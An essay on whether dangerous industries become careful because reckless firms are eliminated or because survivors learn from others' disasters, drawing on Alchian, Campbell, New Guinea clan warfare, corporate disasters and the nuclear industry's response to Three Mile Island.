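# Learning from other actors' disasters as an alternative to selection by elimination

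## Two ways a group of actors can become more careful

A group of companies or states that do something dangerous can become more careful either because the careless ones disappear or because the others learn from their disasters. Suppose an airline lets its crews take off with ice on the wings, and one of its planes crashes. Passengers stay away, insurers withdraw, and within a year the airline closes. The average airline is now more careful, although no surviving airline has changed its procedures. Now suppose the other airlines read the investigators' report, find that their own crews sometimes skip the check for ice, and make the check compulsory. This raises the average level of care again, and would have done so even if the first airline had stayed in business.

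The closure is an example of *selection by elimination*, in which a population becomes more careful because its reckless members die, fail or are absorbed by competitors, while careful ones remain. The new rule about ice is an example of *learning from others' disasters*, or vicarious learning, in which an actor changes its practice because of harm to another actor. An actor can be a company, a state or any other body that decides how to run a dangerous activity.

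Either process can stop partway. If only a few airlines adopt the ice check, those airlines have learned something, but most passengers are no safer. *Convergence on caution* happens only when most actors in a population, including former laggards, adopt the safer practice and keep it.

### Survival and imitation in a market

Both processes appear in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950), an economics article that is not about safety. Armen Alchian objected to the usual assumption that firms choose whatever action will bring the largest profit. Under uncertainty, every action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap, so no firm can tell beforehand which action will turn out best. To stay in business, a firm needs to make some profit, whether by foresight or by luck. Firms that make losses drop out, so an economist can predict what the surviving firms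 will look like without assuming that any of them had foresight.

Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, though none of them knew it had petrol and none changed course. In Alchian's wording, survivors who seem to have adapted to their environment may simply have been "adopted" by it.

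Selection by elimination may not leave the most careful firms in business. Alchian himself observed that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful. An airline that skips the ice check saves a little money every day and usually avoids a crash. If crashes are rare enough, its careful rival may go bankrupt first.

Long survival is also weak evidence that an actor is careful. Alchian borrowed an example from Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. Similarly, an airline that has flown for thirty years without a crash may be careful, or it may just have been lucky.

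"Reckless" has to mean running larger risks, whatever the outcome. Alchian wrote that people who break the rules and succeed "become" innovators, and people who break them and fail "become" reckless. If we call an airline reckless only because it crashed, the claim that crashes remove reckless airlines is true by definition.

Firms also adapt on purpose, and Alchian described two ways they do it. One is trial and error, which leads to a good result only if a firm can tell a successful trial from a failed one and can reach that result by steady improvement. (A short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of one rock but has no assurance of reaching the top of the heap.) When conditions keep changing, a firm can't properly compare its trials, and trial and error "becomes survival or death". Nuclear plant operators have a simpler reason not to rely on trial and error, since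 the harm from several meltdowns would be unacceptable.

The other way is imitation. In Alchian's account, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because copying spares them a decision they could be blamed for. Learning from a disaster is harder than copying success. Actors must work out what a failed actor did and stop doing it, but a failure has many possible causes, and the people who know most about it often have reason to keep quiet. Copying success can even make firms less careful. If the airline that skips the ice check earns more, its rivals may well skip the check too.

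Evolutionary economists see the article as a revival of their tradition, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the principle of maximisation. If the market removes every firm that strays far from the best policy, the survivors will look as though they had calculated it. This would hold for safety only if disasters were frequent and hit the careless firms.

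### Learning as a substitute for dying

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave a more general account of how learning can replace elimination. He coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" for the study of knowledge as a product of variation and selection. As Gary Cziko explains in *Without Miracles* (1995), Campbell held that every real gain in knowledge goes back to blind trials, some of which fail and some of which last. At the lowest level, the trials are living creatures, and death removes the ones that fail. At higher levels, shortcuts substitute for what Campbell called the "life-and-death winnowing of organic evolution".

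Cziko's example is a blind man who has to find his way out of a strange house. If he feels along the walls with his hands, he may fall down the stairs. With a long cane he is still blind, but the cane reaches the stairs before his foot does. Campbell's term for such a stand-in is a *vicarious selector*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes it as knowledge, retained from earlier trials, that screens new trials before they reach the environment. The philosopher Karl Popper applied the same idea to scientific theories. Because people can set their ideas down in symbols, outside their own bodies, criticism can destroy the ideas without harming the people.

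Campbell extended the idea to groups. A scout explores so that the rest of the band doesn't have to. An animal can benefit from watching the consequences of another's acts, "even or especially when these acts are fatal to the model" (the animal being watched). Campbell's example is apes' aversion to dismembered ape bodies and to the places where they find them. Language lets people learn from events they didn't witness. For example, a pilot can read about ice on the wings of a plane that crashed on another continent before she was born.

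One equation covers both kinds of filter. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives, the share of a type in the next period is

p′ = p × w / w̄

where p is its present share, w its fitness (the factor by which it tends to grow) and w̄ the average fitness of the population. In biology, fitness includes rates of death and reproduction. In the spread of a practice, it includes the chance that others take the practice up and the chance that they reject it. Take sixty airlines, of which thirty check for ice. If fifteen of the careless ones close, thirty of the remaining forty-five airlines check, or two thirds. If ten of the careless ones adopt the check instead, forty of sixty do, which is also two thirds. The share of careful airlines therefore cannot settle which process was at work. For that one has to know who changed, when, and for what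 reason.

Campbell thought that learners have to reconstruct a lesson for themselves. A child who hears a tune has to find it again by trying out sounds and comparing them with the memory. Similarly, an airline that reads about a crash has to build its own version of the remedy, and may build it badly. Old knowledge can also mislead when circumstances change, as the belief in an earth-centred universe did after serving astronomers well. The analogy with evolution gives no reason to expect eventual agreement either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biological evolution tends to produce diversity, whereas science is usually thought to converge on the truth. Whether an industry converges on caution has to be determined case by case.

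Christensen and Hooker (1999) raise a deeper objection in *The Organization of Knowledge*, that Campbell never satisfactorily explained what makes a stand-in adequate. Their own answer is organisation, meaning how the stand-in regulates behaviour. For an industry, that depends on practical matters such as who investigates, who reads the findings and who can make a reluctant company act on them.

### From one actor's disaster to another's practice

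One actor's disaster makes the others safer only if five things happen: the disaster becomes known, someone finds its cause, other actors see that they share the cause, a remedy exists, and something makes the laggards adopt the remedy and keep it. If each had an independent 80% chance of happening, all five would happen about a third of the time.

A crash that kills a hundred people is hard to hide, so the events that other actors never hear about are mostly smaller ones. A *near miss* is an event that could have become a disaster but did little or no harm. A *precursor* is an earlier, milder event that showed the same fault as a later disaster, so people can identify it with certainty only after the disaster. A *warning shot* is a non-fatal event that shows a larger danger and might prompt action against it. People can learn from all three without suffering a disaster, but all three are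 easy to hide. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, lists fear, blame and worry about reputation and legal proceedings among the barriers to learning. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argued for systems that encourage people to report more incidents, on the theory that the reports lead to improvements and make later incidents less severe. If that is right, a rising count of reported incidents can be a good sign, and a company with no reported incidents may just have staff who are afraid to report them.

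The cause that investigators find depends partly on when they stop asking why. If they conclude that a crew forgot to check for ice, the lesson prevents the same accident on the same route. If they go on to ask why the timetable left the crew only four minutes for the check, the lesson may also prevent accidents unrelated to ice.

An observer won't learn from even a well-explained disaster if they think it is irrelevant to them. *Distancing* is the habit of dismissing another actor's disaster because that actor seems different. The name comes from Cook and Woods's *Distancing Through Differencing*, a study of a chemical fire in a large high-technology factory. The fire started during maintenance on a machine, and safety systems detected it, cut off the flow of chemicals and put it out. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers took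 a narrow view of the precursor event. Cook and Woods found that people who review an incident dwell on the differences between their own situation and the place, people, organisation and circumstances involved in the incident.

Distancing is hard to argue against because some of those differences are real, though others are imagined. The other airline did fly older planes, but that difference matters only if the age of the planes had something to do with the crash.

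How sure should an observer be before it acts? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition, originally about organisms that respond to imperfect signals, which fits the case well. Acting on one's own judgement of whether a disaster is relevant beats always carrying on as before when

hit rate / false-alarm rate > (chance that the fault is absent × cost of a needless change) / (chance that the fault is present × gain from a needed change)

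The hit rate is how often the observer judges that a disaster applies to it when it does, and the false-alarm rate is how often it judges that one does when it does not. As an invented example, suppose that one foreign crash in ten exposes a fault that an airline shares, that a needless change costs $1 million and that a needed one saves $3 million. Acting on its judgments then benefits the airline on average only if its hit rate is more than three times its false-alarm rate. If a needed change saves $90 million, the hit rate need only be more than a tenth of the false-alarm rate, so even an airline that cannot tell relevant crashes from irrelevant ones does better to change every time than never. But if most of that $90 million loss would fall on passengers or neighbours who cannot claim it back, an airline that counts only its own $3 million can dismiss a warning that everyone else would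 want it to heed.

Learning also requires a remedy that someone carries out. Some faults can be fixed only by giving up the activity, and others have a remedy that nobody gets round to. *Why do organizations not learn from incidents* found difficulties at several stages, but most became visible in the planning of actions, the stage between an investigation and any improvement. Participants also mentioned limited expertise and a lack of ownership, which can leave a company knowing what went wrong but with nobody responsible for fixing it.

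The last few actors rarely adopt a costly remedy voluntarily, because an actor that skips it can undercut those that pay for it. Pressure to adopt it can come from a regulator, an insurer, a customer or the industry itself. *Self-regulation* means safety rules that an industry sets and enforces on its own members. A *shared safety body* is an organisation that collects, investigates and spreads the lessons of accidents across an industry or across states. The two can overlap, but a shared safety body may have no power to enforce the lessons it spreads, and an industry can enforce rules without investigating accidents. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), from the European research association ESReDA, also discusses learning inside organisations, between them and in society's regulations and standards.

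An organisation that adopts a remedy may not keep it. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, Liu and Triantis describe a cycle in which an organisation turns its attention to safety after a serious error and then lets that attention fade. A survey taken a year after a disaster may therefore measure the industry when it is most careful. Wood, Koutelos and colleagues (2022) remark in *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* that industry experts widely proclaim the value of learning, but that recent accidents in richer countries cast doubt on how well hazardous industries use what they know.

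### Someone has to survive

Elimination and learning both require someone to survive the disaster. Campbell's ape can learn from another ape's death because it is still alive. If a single accident killed careful and reckless actors alike, no careful actors would remain to take over the industry, and no one would be left to learn from the accident.

Elimination and learning depend on different kinds of harm. Elimination works only when the harm falls on the actor who took the risk and is severe enough to eliminate it. An accident that kills a company's neighbours but leaves the company solvent does not remove the company that took the risk. Actors can learn from much less, even from a near miss in which nobody was hurt, provided that the small event reveals the same fault that would cause a larger disaster and there is time to act before the larger one happens. If the larger disaster would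 leave no survivors, elimination cannot make the group more careful, and actors can learn only from the smaller events.

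## What elimination achieves, and how slowly

The best measurements of elimination among human groups come from wars in the New Guinea highlands. Before colonial governments arrived, neighbouring clans there fought often, and some clans ceased to exist. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used ethnographers' accounts of these wars to test the theory of *cultural group selection*. According to this theory, a custom that helps a group, such as defending one's neighbours, becomes common because groups with the custom replace groups without it.

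### Clans that disappeared

In the five populations whose records allowed estimates, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared each generation, according to Richerson and Boyd's *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality* (1997). The median was 16.7%, according to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented peoples, 18% of clans disappeared every 25 years, and the ethnographer Mervyn Meggitt estimated that war killed 35% of the men. Allowing for the quality of the data, Richerson and Boyd put the long-run extinction rate for groups in the whole area at 10% to 20% per generation.

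A high rate of group extinction spreads a custom only if groups with that custom replace the ones that die out. In New Guinea they could, because every new group formed when an existing group split, and the groups that split were usually large and successful. The new group began with its parent's customs. If random migrants had founded the new groups, each would have begun with a mixture of customs, and the differences between groups would soon have disappeared.

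The researchers calculated from these rates that a helpful institution that starts out rare would need about a thousand years to become common. The equation for changing shares in the previous section gives a similar figure. Suppose that 1% of groups have a helpful custom, that 15% of the groups without it disappear in each generation, and that no group with it does. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.85 per generation, and the custom reaches 90% of groups after 42 generations, or about 1,050 years. This would take about 450 years at the highest extinction rate in the data and about 10,500 at the lowest.

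That calculation favors elimination because it assumes that the custom protects a group completely. If the custom only halves a group's chance of disappearing, the spread takes about two thousand years. Nobody has observed such a spread in New Guinea, and Richerson and Boyd acknowledge that there is little evidence there of differences between groups that lasted long or led directly to extinctions. The thousand-year estimate therefore combines a measured rate of group extinction with an assumed benefit from the custom.

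The advantage itself is better documented in the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's study of the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples in southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth (the cattle a groom's family gives the bride's) held together larger tribes, which could put more men into a fight. During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory.

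Elimination did not usually mean killing everyone in either place. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that most members of a beaten New Guinea clan survived, fled and joined other groups, but the clan ceased to exist as a unit. The winners' customs could survive this influx only if the refugees adopted their hosts' ways, so the theory relies on people's tendency to conform and on punishment for those who don't. Even here, then, much of the change came from survivors adopting new customs.

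Turchin adds that clans in New Guinea often vanished, but whole language groups very rarely did, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. Clans mostly fought other clans that spoke the same language and presumably shared many of the same customs, so the larger groups stayed much the same however many clans disappeared. Similarly, if every airline in a country skips the check for ice, bankruptcies among them will not make flying there any safer.

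### Copying the neighbours

Groups can also adopt a good custom without any group losing a war. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) started from a standard model of imitation in which people compare their success with others' and tend to copy whoever is doing better. They then divided the population into groups, so that people mostly meet members of their own group but sometimes meet outsiders.

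Many good norms are hard to start because they benefit a person only when enough others already follow them. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms* gives the example of language, where a word is useful only if others use it too. Similarly, a fishing village might keep its boats ashore when a storm threatens and fine any skipper who sails. If the neighboring villages have no such fines, a skipper there who stays ashore alone just loses a day's catch. Both arrangements are stable, although fewer people drown in the first village and it is better off.

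Suppose skippers in a village do better by staying ashore once 40% of them do it, because enough people will then support fining those who sail. Skippers in the next village notice how well the first is doing, and some copy it. If copying raises the share there to only 30%, the practice dies out again, but if it reaches 45%, local pressure leads the remaining skippers to stay ashore too, and the second village becomes an example for the third. The rule can spread along the whole coast this way without any village disappearing.

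With too little contact, the neighbours never reach 40%. With too much, the skippers in the first village spend most of their time among people who sail in storms, and the rule may collapse where it began.

Boyd and Richerson showed that helpful norms can spread rapidly in this way under plausible conditions, and that norms from different groups can combine. A village could take its storm rule from one neighbour and its net-size rule from another. Elimination, by contrast, can only multiply combinations that some surviving group already has.

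"Rapidly" here describes the speed of change in a mathematical model, whereas the thousand-year figure is based partly on counts of real clans, so the two speeds aren't strictly comparable. Historical cases of the imitation mechanism are also less certain. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study from the Amazon, mentions that the mechanism may explain the spread of early Christian norms of mutual aid.

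Some critics doubt that imitation of this kind is group selection at all. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether a trait that spreads within a new group must be benefiting the individuals who adopt it. His doubt helps clarify how the model applies to industries becoming careful, because it treats the model as an account of learning. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but questions whether people take over norms as passively as the models suppose. He argues that individuals and groups evaluate norms and, where they can, shape them in their own interest. If he is right, a group can adopt a good rule before any neighbour has shown that it works, and can reject a proven one that doesn't suit its more powerful members.

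The storm rule also spreads only because the village that has it is visibly better off. When disasters are rare, as with the airlines and the ice check, a careful company seldom looks better off than its careless rivals, so the rivals have little reason to copy it until one of them has an accident.

### What became of four companies

A bankruptcy court can close a company much faster than a war can break up a clan. But of four companies that suffered some of the best-known disasters of the past 50 years, only one closed, and not mainly because of its carelessness.

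ValuJet comes closest to the reckless actor in the theory. The low-fare Atlanta airline grew from two planes to about fifty in under three years. In February 1996, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider making it requalify for its licence. In May, one of its jets caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed a maintenance contractor, SabreTech, which had packed oxygen generators as cargo without safety caps. They also faulted ValuJet for failing to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA for not requiring fire protection in that type of cargo hold.

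The crash ended the ValuJet brand, but the business survived and apparently reformed. ValuJet stopped flying in June under pressure from the FAA and started again at the end of September with a smaller fleet. In 1997 it bought a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. By the time Southwest Airlines acquired it in 2011, the company had changed its managers, replaced its old planes and flown without another fatal crash. Southwest retired the AirTran name three years later. SabreTech, which few passengers had heard of, did go out of business.

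Pan Am is the airline that closed. In December 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people, 11 of them on the ground. Pan Am had let the suitcase travel without checking that its owner was on board, and in 1992 a New York jury found the airline guilty of wilful misconduct over its security. The danger was already well known, because in 1985 a bomb in the bag of a passenger who never boarded had destroyed an Air India jet and killed 329 people.

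Pan Am no longer existed by the time of the verdict. It had filed for bankruptcy in January 1991 and stopped flying that December. Lockerbie frightened passengers away, but Pan Am had been losing money for most of the 1980s. It had few domestic routes to feed its international flights, had paid heavily for another airline, and had already sold its Pacific routes to United. The Gulf crisis of 1990 then raised fuel prices and cut demand. A richer airline with the same lax security would probably have survived, as state-owned Air India did. Delta and United bought most of the remaining routes, and thousands of staff went to Delta, much as members of a beaten clan joined their relatives. About 7,500 people lost their jobs on the last day.

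Union Carbide shrank and was later sold after the gas leak at its Indian subsidiary's plant in Bhopal in December 1984. Its share price fell, and in 1985 a smaller company, GAF, tried to take it over. Union Carbide escaped by borrowing heavily to buy back more than half of its shares, and sold its batteries, antifreeze and other consumer brands to pay down the debt. Bhopal contributed to the shrinking through this takeover bid. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989 and sold its stake in the subsidiary in 1994. Dow Chemical bought what was left in 2001, sixteen years after the leak, at a time when large companies in the industry were merging for ordinary commercial reasons. Union Carbide still exists as a Dow subsidiary.

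The plant at Bhopal never resumed production, and its workers lost their jobs. Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the same toxic chemical. It passed to the French company Rhône-Poulenc in 1986 and later to Bayer, and continued to make the chemical until about 2010. A new owner may manage a plant more carefully, but the hazard remains until someone alters the plant.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was too important to close. After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011 it owed more compensation than it could pay, but it also supplied electricity to the Tokyo region, and the victims needed it to keep paying them. In July 2012 a state-backed fund put in a trillion yen and took just over half of the voting rights. Senior executives left, but most of the staff stayed. TEPCO gave up all ten of its reactors in Fukushima prefecture but kept the seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.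 In 2021 the nuclear regulator barred it from running that plant because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of 2023, and TEPCO restarted one of the reactors in January 2026. A parliamentary inquiry had called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed both TEPCO and its regulators, so recklessness played a large part in the disaster, but it did not determine whether the company survived.

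Four famous cases are a poor sample, and disasters may well put small companies out of business more often, as SabreTech's fate suggests. But in these four cases, survival depended mainly on how much money the company had and how badly others needed the company, neither of which has much to do with how carefully it ran its operations.

### Ten reckless actors

Suppose that ten reckless actors each have a 2% chance of disaster every year, and that a disaster always destroys the actor that has it, but the others learn nothing from it. The number of reckless actors then falls by 2% a year on average, so going from ten to five takes about 34 years (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5) and five disasters.

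Now suppose that each disaster destroys nobody but leads 30% of the remaining reckless actors to become careful. Ten reckless actors produce a disaster every five years on average, and the first leaves seven. Those seven take about seven years on average to produce another, which leaves 4.9. Learning reaches roughly the same point in about 12 years, after two disasters.

The advantage depends heavily on how many actors each disaster converts:

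| Reckless actors converted by each disaster | Disasters until about five remain | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 49 |
| 13% | 5 | 34 |
| 20% | 3 | 19 |
| 30% | 2 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

If about 13% of companies take another company's disaster seriously, learning is no better than elimination by either measure. At 10% it is worse, and the industry would become careful faster if disasters destroyed the companies that had them.

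Disasters often don't destroy the actors responsible, as ValuJet, Union Carbide and TEPCO show. If only one disaster in four eliminates the actor responsible and nobody learns anything, halving the number of reckless actors takes about 138 years and twenty disasters. Learning compares well with that rate even if it converts only 10% of reckless actors.

Learning also slows down as it succeeds, because fewer reckless actors cause fewer disasters to learn from. At 30% conversion, the expected wait between disasters lengthens from 5 years to 7, 10, 15, 21 and 30. Getting down to about one reckless actor takes six disasters and 88 years, compared with nine disasters and about 96 years for elimination that never fails, so learning has lost most of its lead in time by then. Elimination removes one reckless actor per disaster however many are left, while learning at 30% removes more than one only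 while at least four remain. The example also keeps the conversion rate constant, although the last few actors are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

If one new reckless actor arrives every five years, elimination makes no progress, because disasters remove one of the ten reckless actors just as often. Learning with 30% conversion brings the number down to about six, which means a disaster about every nine years. If a newcomer arrives only every twenty years, elimination does slightly better than learning, leaving about two and a half reckless actors rather than about three. A growing industry that attracts many inexperienced companies therefore has more to gain from learning than a settled one.

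These figures assume that converted actors stay careful. If instead 2% of careful actors lapse each year and there are no newcomers, then at 30% conversion the number of reckless actors levels off at a little over four out of ten. At that level, each disaster converts about as many actors as have lapsed since the previous one. The group never converges on caution, and without further disasters it would become less careful.

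Smaller events could make up for the shortage of disasters. Suppose that near misses are ten times as common as disasters and that each converts 5% of the remaining reckless actors, while disasters convert nobody. About five reckless actors are left after fourteen near misses, which take about ten years, during which the group can expect one or two disasters. That is slightly faster than if actors learned only from disasters and each disaster converted 30% of the remaining reckless actors, provided that the other actors hear about the near misses.

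## Three Mile Island and the American nuclear industry

On 24 September 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the fault in time and the event had no serious consequences. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors.

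### The warning from Davis-Besse

In such a reactor, water carries heat out of the core at 500 to 600°F. High pressure keeps the water from boiling. John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the inquiry into the accident, compared this to a pressure cooker in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979). A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady. When the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens, lets steam out and closes again. If the relief valve fails to close, operators can shut the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

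Operators also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system held. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, their training and simulators had taught them that level and pressure always move together. But when there is a hole at the top of the pressurizer, the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The gauge then reads high while the reactor is losing water.

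The water level misled the operators at Davis-Besse, but they escaped damage because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, found that several people had understood the danger more than a year before the accident. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the misleading water level and sent his analysis to both the manufacturer and the NRC, but nobody told the other plants.

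At Babcock & Wilcox, a technical doubt held up the warning. Bert Dunn, the engineer who wrote it, wanted operators to leave the emergency pumps running. Colleagues in another department worried that this would fill the whole system with water, and in August 1978 they asked a third department about it. They still had no proper answer when the accident happened the following March.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, learned about the accident from television. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalled his disbelief that the staff at Three Mile Island hadn't known what had happened at his plant. The remedy was a short instruction that would have cost almost nothing, but no one was responsible for getting it to every plant.

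### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped, so the generators could no longer remove heat from the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

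A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and sent in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. No instrument measured the water around the core.

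The operators had other signs. About 32 minutes into the accident, thermometers at the core's outlet went above their range, but the operators blamed faulty instruments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. More than 100 alarms had gone off, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

The valve stayed open for more than two hours, long enough for the water to drop below the top of the core. The fuel overheated and partly melted. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

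Very little radiation escaped, so the accident was a near miss for the people nearby. About two million of them received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, and more if it couldn't. The reactor never ran again. The National Academies note that the accident nearly bankrupted the owner, Metropolitan Edison, and its parent company.

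### The response

In October 1979, Kemeny's commission blamed the accident on poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room as well as the operators' mistakes, and called for a systematic exchange of operating experience across the industry. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, although a federal study had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. By that study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this one within the 400 or so reactor-years it had already run. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

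The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and eventually stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. NRC's *Issue 125* describes how every reactor of this type got an acoustic monitor on the pipe behind the relief valve, so that operators could check whether the valve had closed. In June 1985 the relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open again, during a much more serious loss of cooling water, and this time an operator quickly shut the block valve as a precaution.

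The companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, a safety body that they fund and whose board consists of their executives. By the end of 1980, every American company that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, and his successor, Zack Pate, had spent 22 years in the navy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Zack Pate remembered as statesman in nuclear energy industry* (2022). INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

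Plants report unusual events to INPO, whose staff pick out the significant ones and send all members an account of what went wrong and what to do about it. Nobody had this job in 1978. Every couple of years, teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant, watch people at work, and check whether the plant has acted on these accounts. INPO also accredits training programmes.

After each visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but its president has shown them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant knows that the others have seen its rating. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

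### "Hostages of each other"

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why companies let their peers inspect them. After Three Mile Island, executives realised that the public and the government would hold all of them responsible for an accident at any plant. Careful companies could lose their business because of the worst company, so they had a reason to make it improve.

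An invented example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $1 billion and each of fifty other companies $100 million. A precaution that removes a yearly risk of one in a thousand is worth $1 million a year to the owner but $6 million a year to the industry as a whole. If the precaution costs $3 million a year, the owner won't pay for it voluntarily, even though the other companies would want it to.

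The shared danger can't be the whole explanation, because it already existed in 1977, when the companies weren't sharing warnings properly. They had to see what an accident could do to them first. They also had an advantage that many industries lack, because most electricity companies had regional monopolies and could help one another run reactors better without helping a competitor. A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy, since companies that suffer from one another's bad publicity have a reason to keep problems within the industry. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, which could force a company to act when peer pressure failed.

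Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was a test of this. In January 1988 Pate described the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. INPO's inspectors had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were unacceptably low. In April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to complain about a mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar events had already happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them.

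The rating rose slightly that autumn, but on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. According to testimony in the company's own investigation, almost all the control-room operators had slept or been inattentive in the preceding months, and one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had therefore identified a badly run plant more than two years before the shutdown but could not make its owner fix it. The NRC's order stopped the reactors, but management still treated the trouble as confined to the plant. When INPO's team presented its findings in October 1987, the chief executive asked why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. Pate then bypassed him and went to the board. He had already warned the board's committee that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without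 changing how the company managed its reactors. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, he called Peach Bottom an "embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company accepted full responsibility and hired managers from outside, and within months its chairman and president had both left.

### Did the plants become safer?

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), the most careful study of the results, followed 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991. It recorded 5,349 runs, each lasting from a restart to the next shutdown, and estimated how likely a running reactor was to stop unexpectedly. More than 70% of these unplanned outages began with a *scram*, a rapid shutdown that usually happens automatically. A scram protects the reactor, but it also strains the equipment and gives other safety systems a chance to fail.

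Their model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

where h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage after t days of running and h₀(t) is the pattern common to all the reactors. The term bx allows for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling. Each reactor has its own value of a in each period, so a fall in a means that the reactor has become less likely to stop unexpectedly in the same circumstances.

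| Period | Average risk of an unplanned outage, relative to 1976–79 (95% interval) | Scrams starting an unplanned outage, per year of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| 1980–85 | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) | 5.6 |
| 1986–91 | 0.51 (0.46–0.56) | 2.6 |

The last column is a simple calculation from the study's counts, with no allowance for circumstances.

The study compares the same reactors over time, so the improvement must have come from changes at the plants rather than from careless plants closing. The changes were slow, and most of the reduction came after 1985. David and colleagues point out that many of the reforms were large projects that took years. For example, the industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

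The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Twelve of the fifteen riskiest showed a statistically significant fall in risk, compared with three of the fifteen least risky. Based on the study's estimates for individual plants, average risk fell by about 57% in the first group (excluding one reactor that never ran in the last period) and by about 38% in the second. The plants seem to have converged on caution, but only partly, since the worst was still about eight times as likely as the best to have an unplanned outage. Peach Bottom's two reactors hardly improved, and by 1986–91 they had the third- and fourth-highest risks in the sample.

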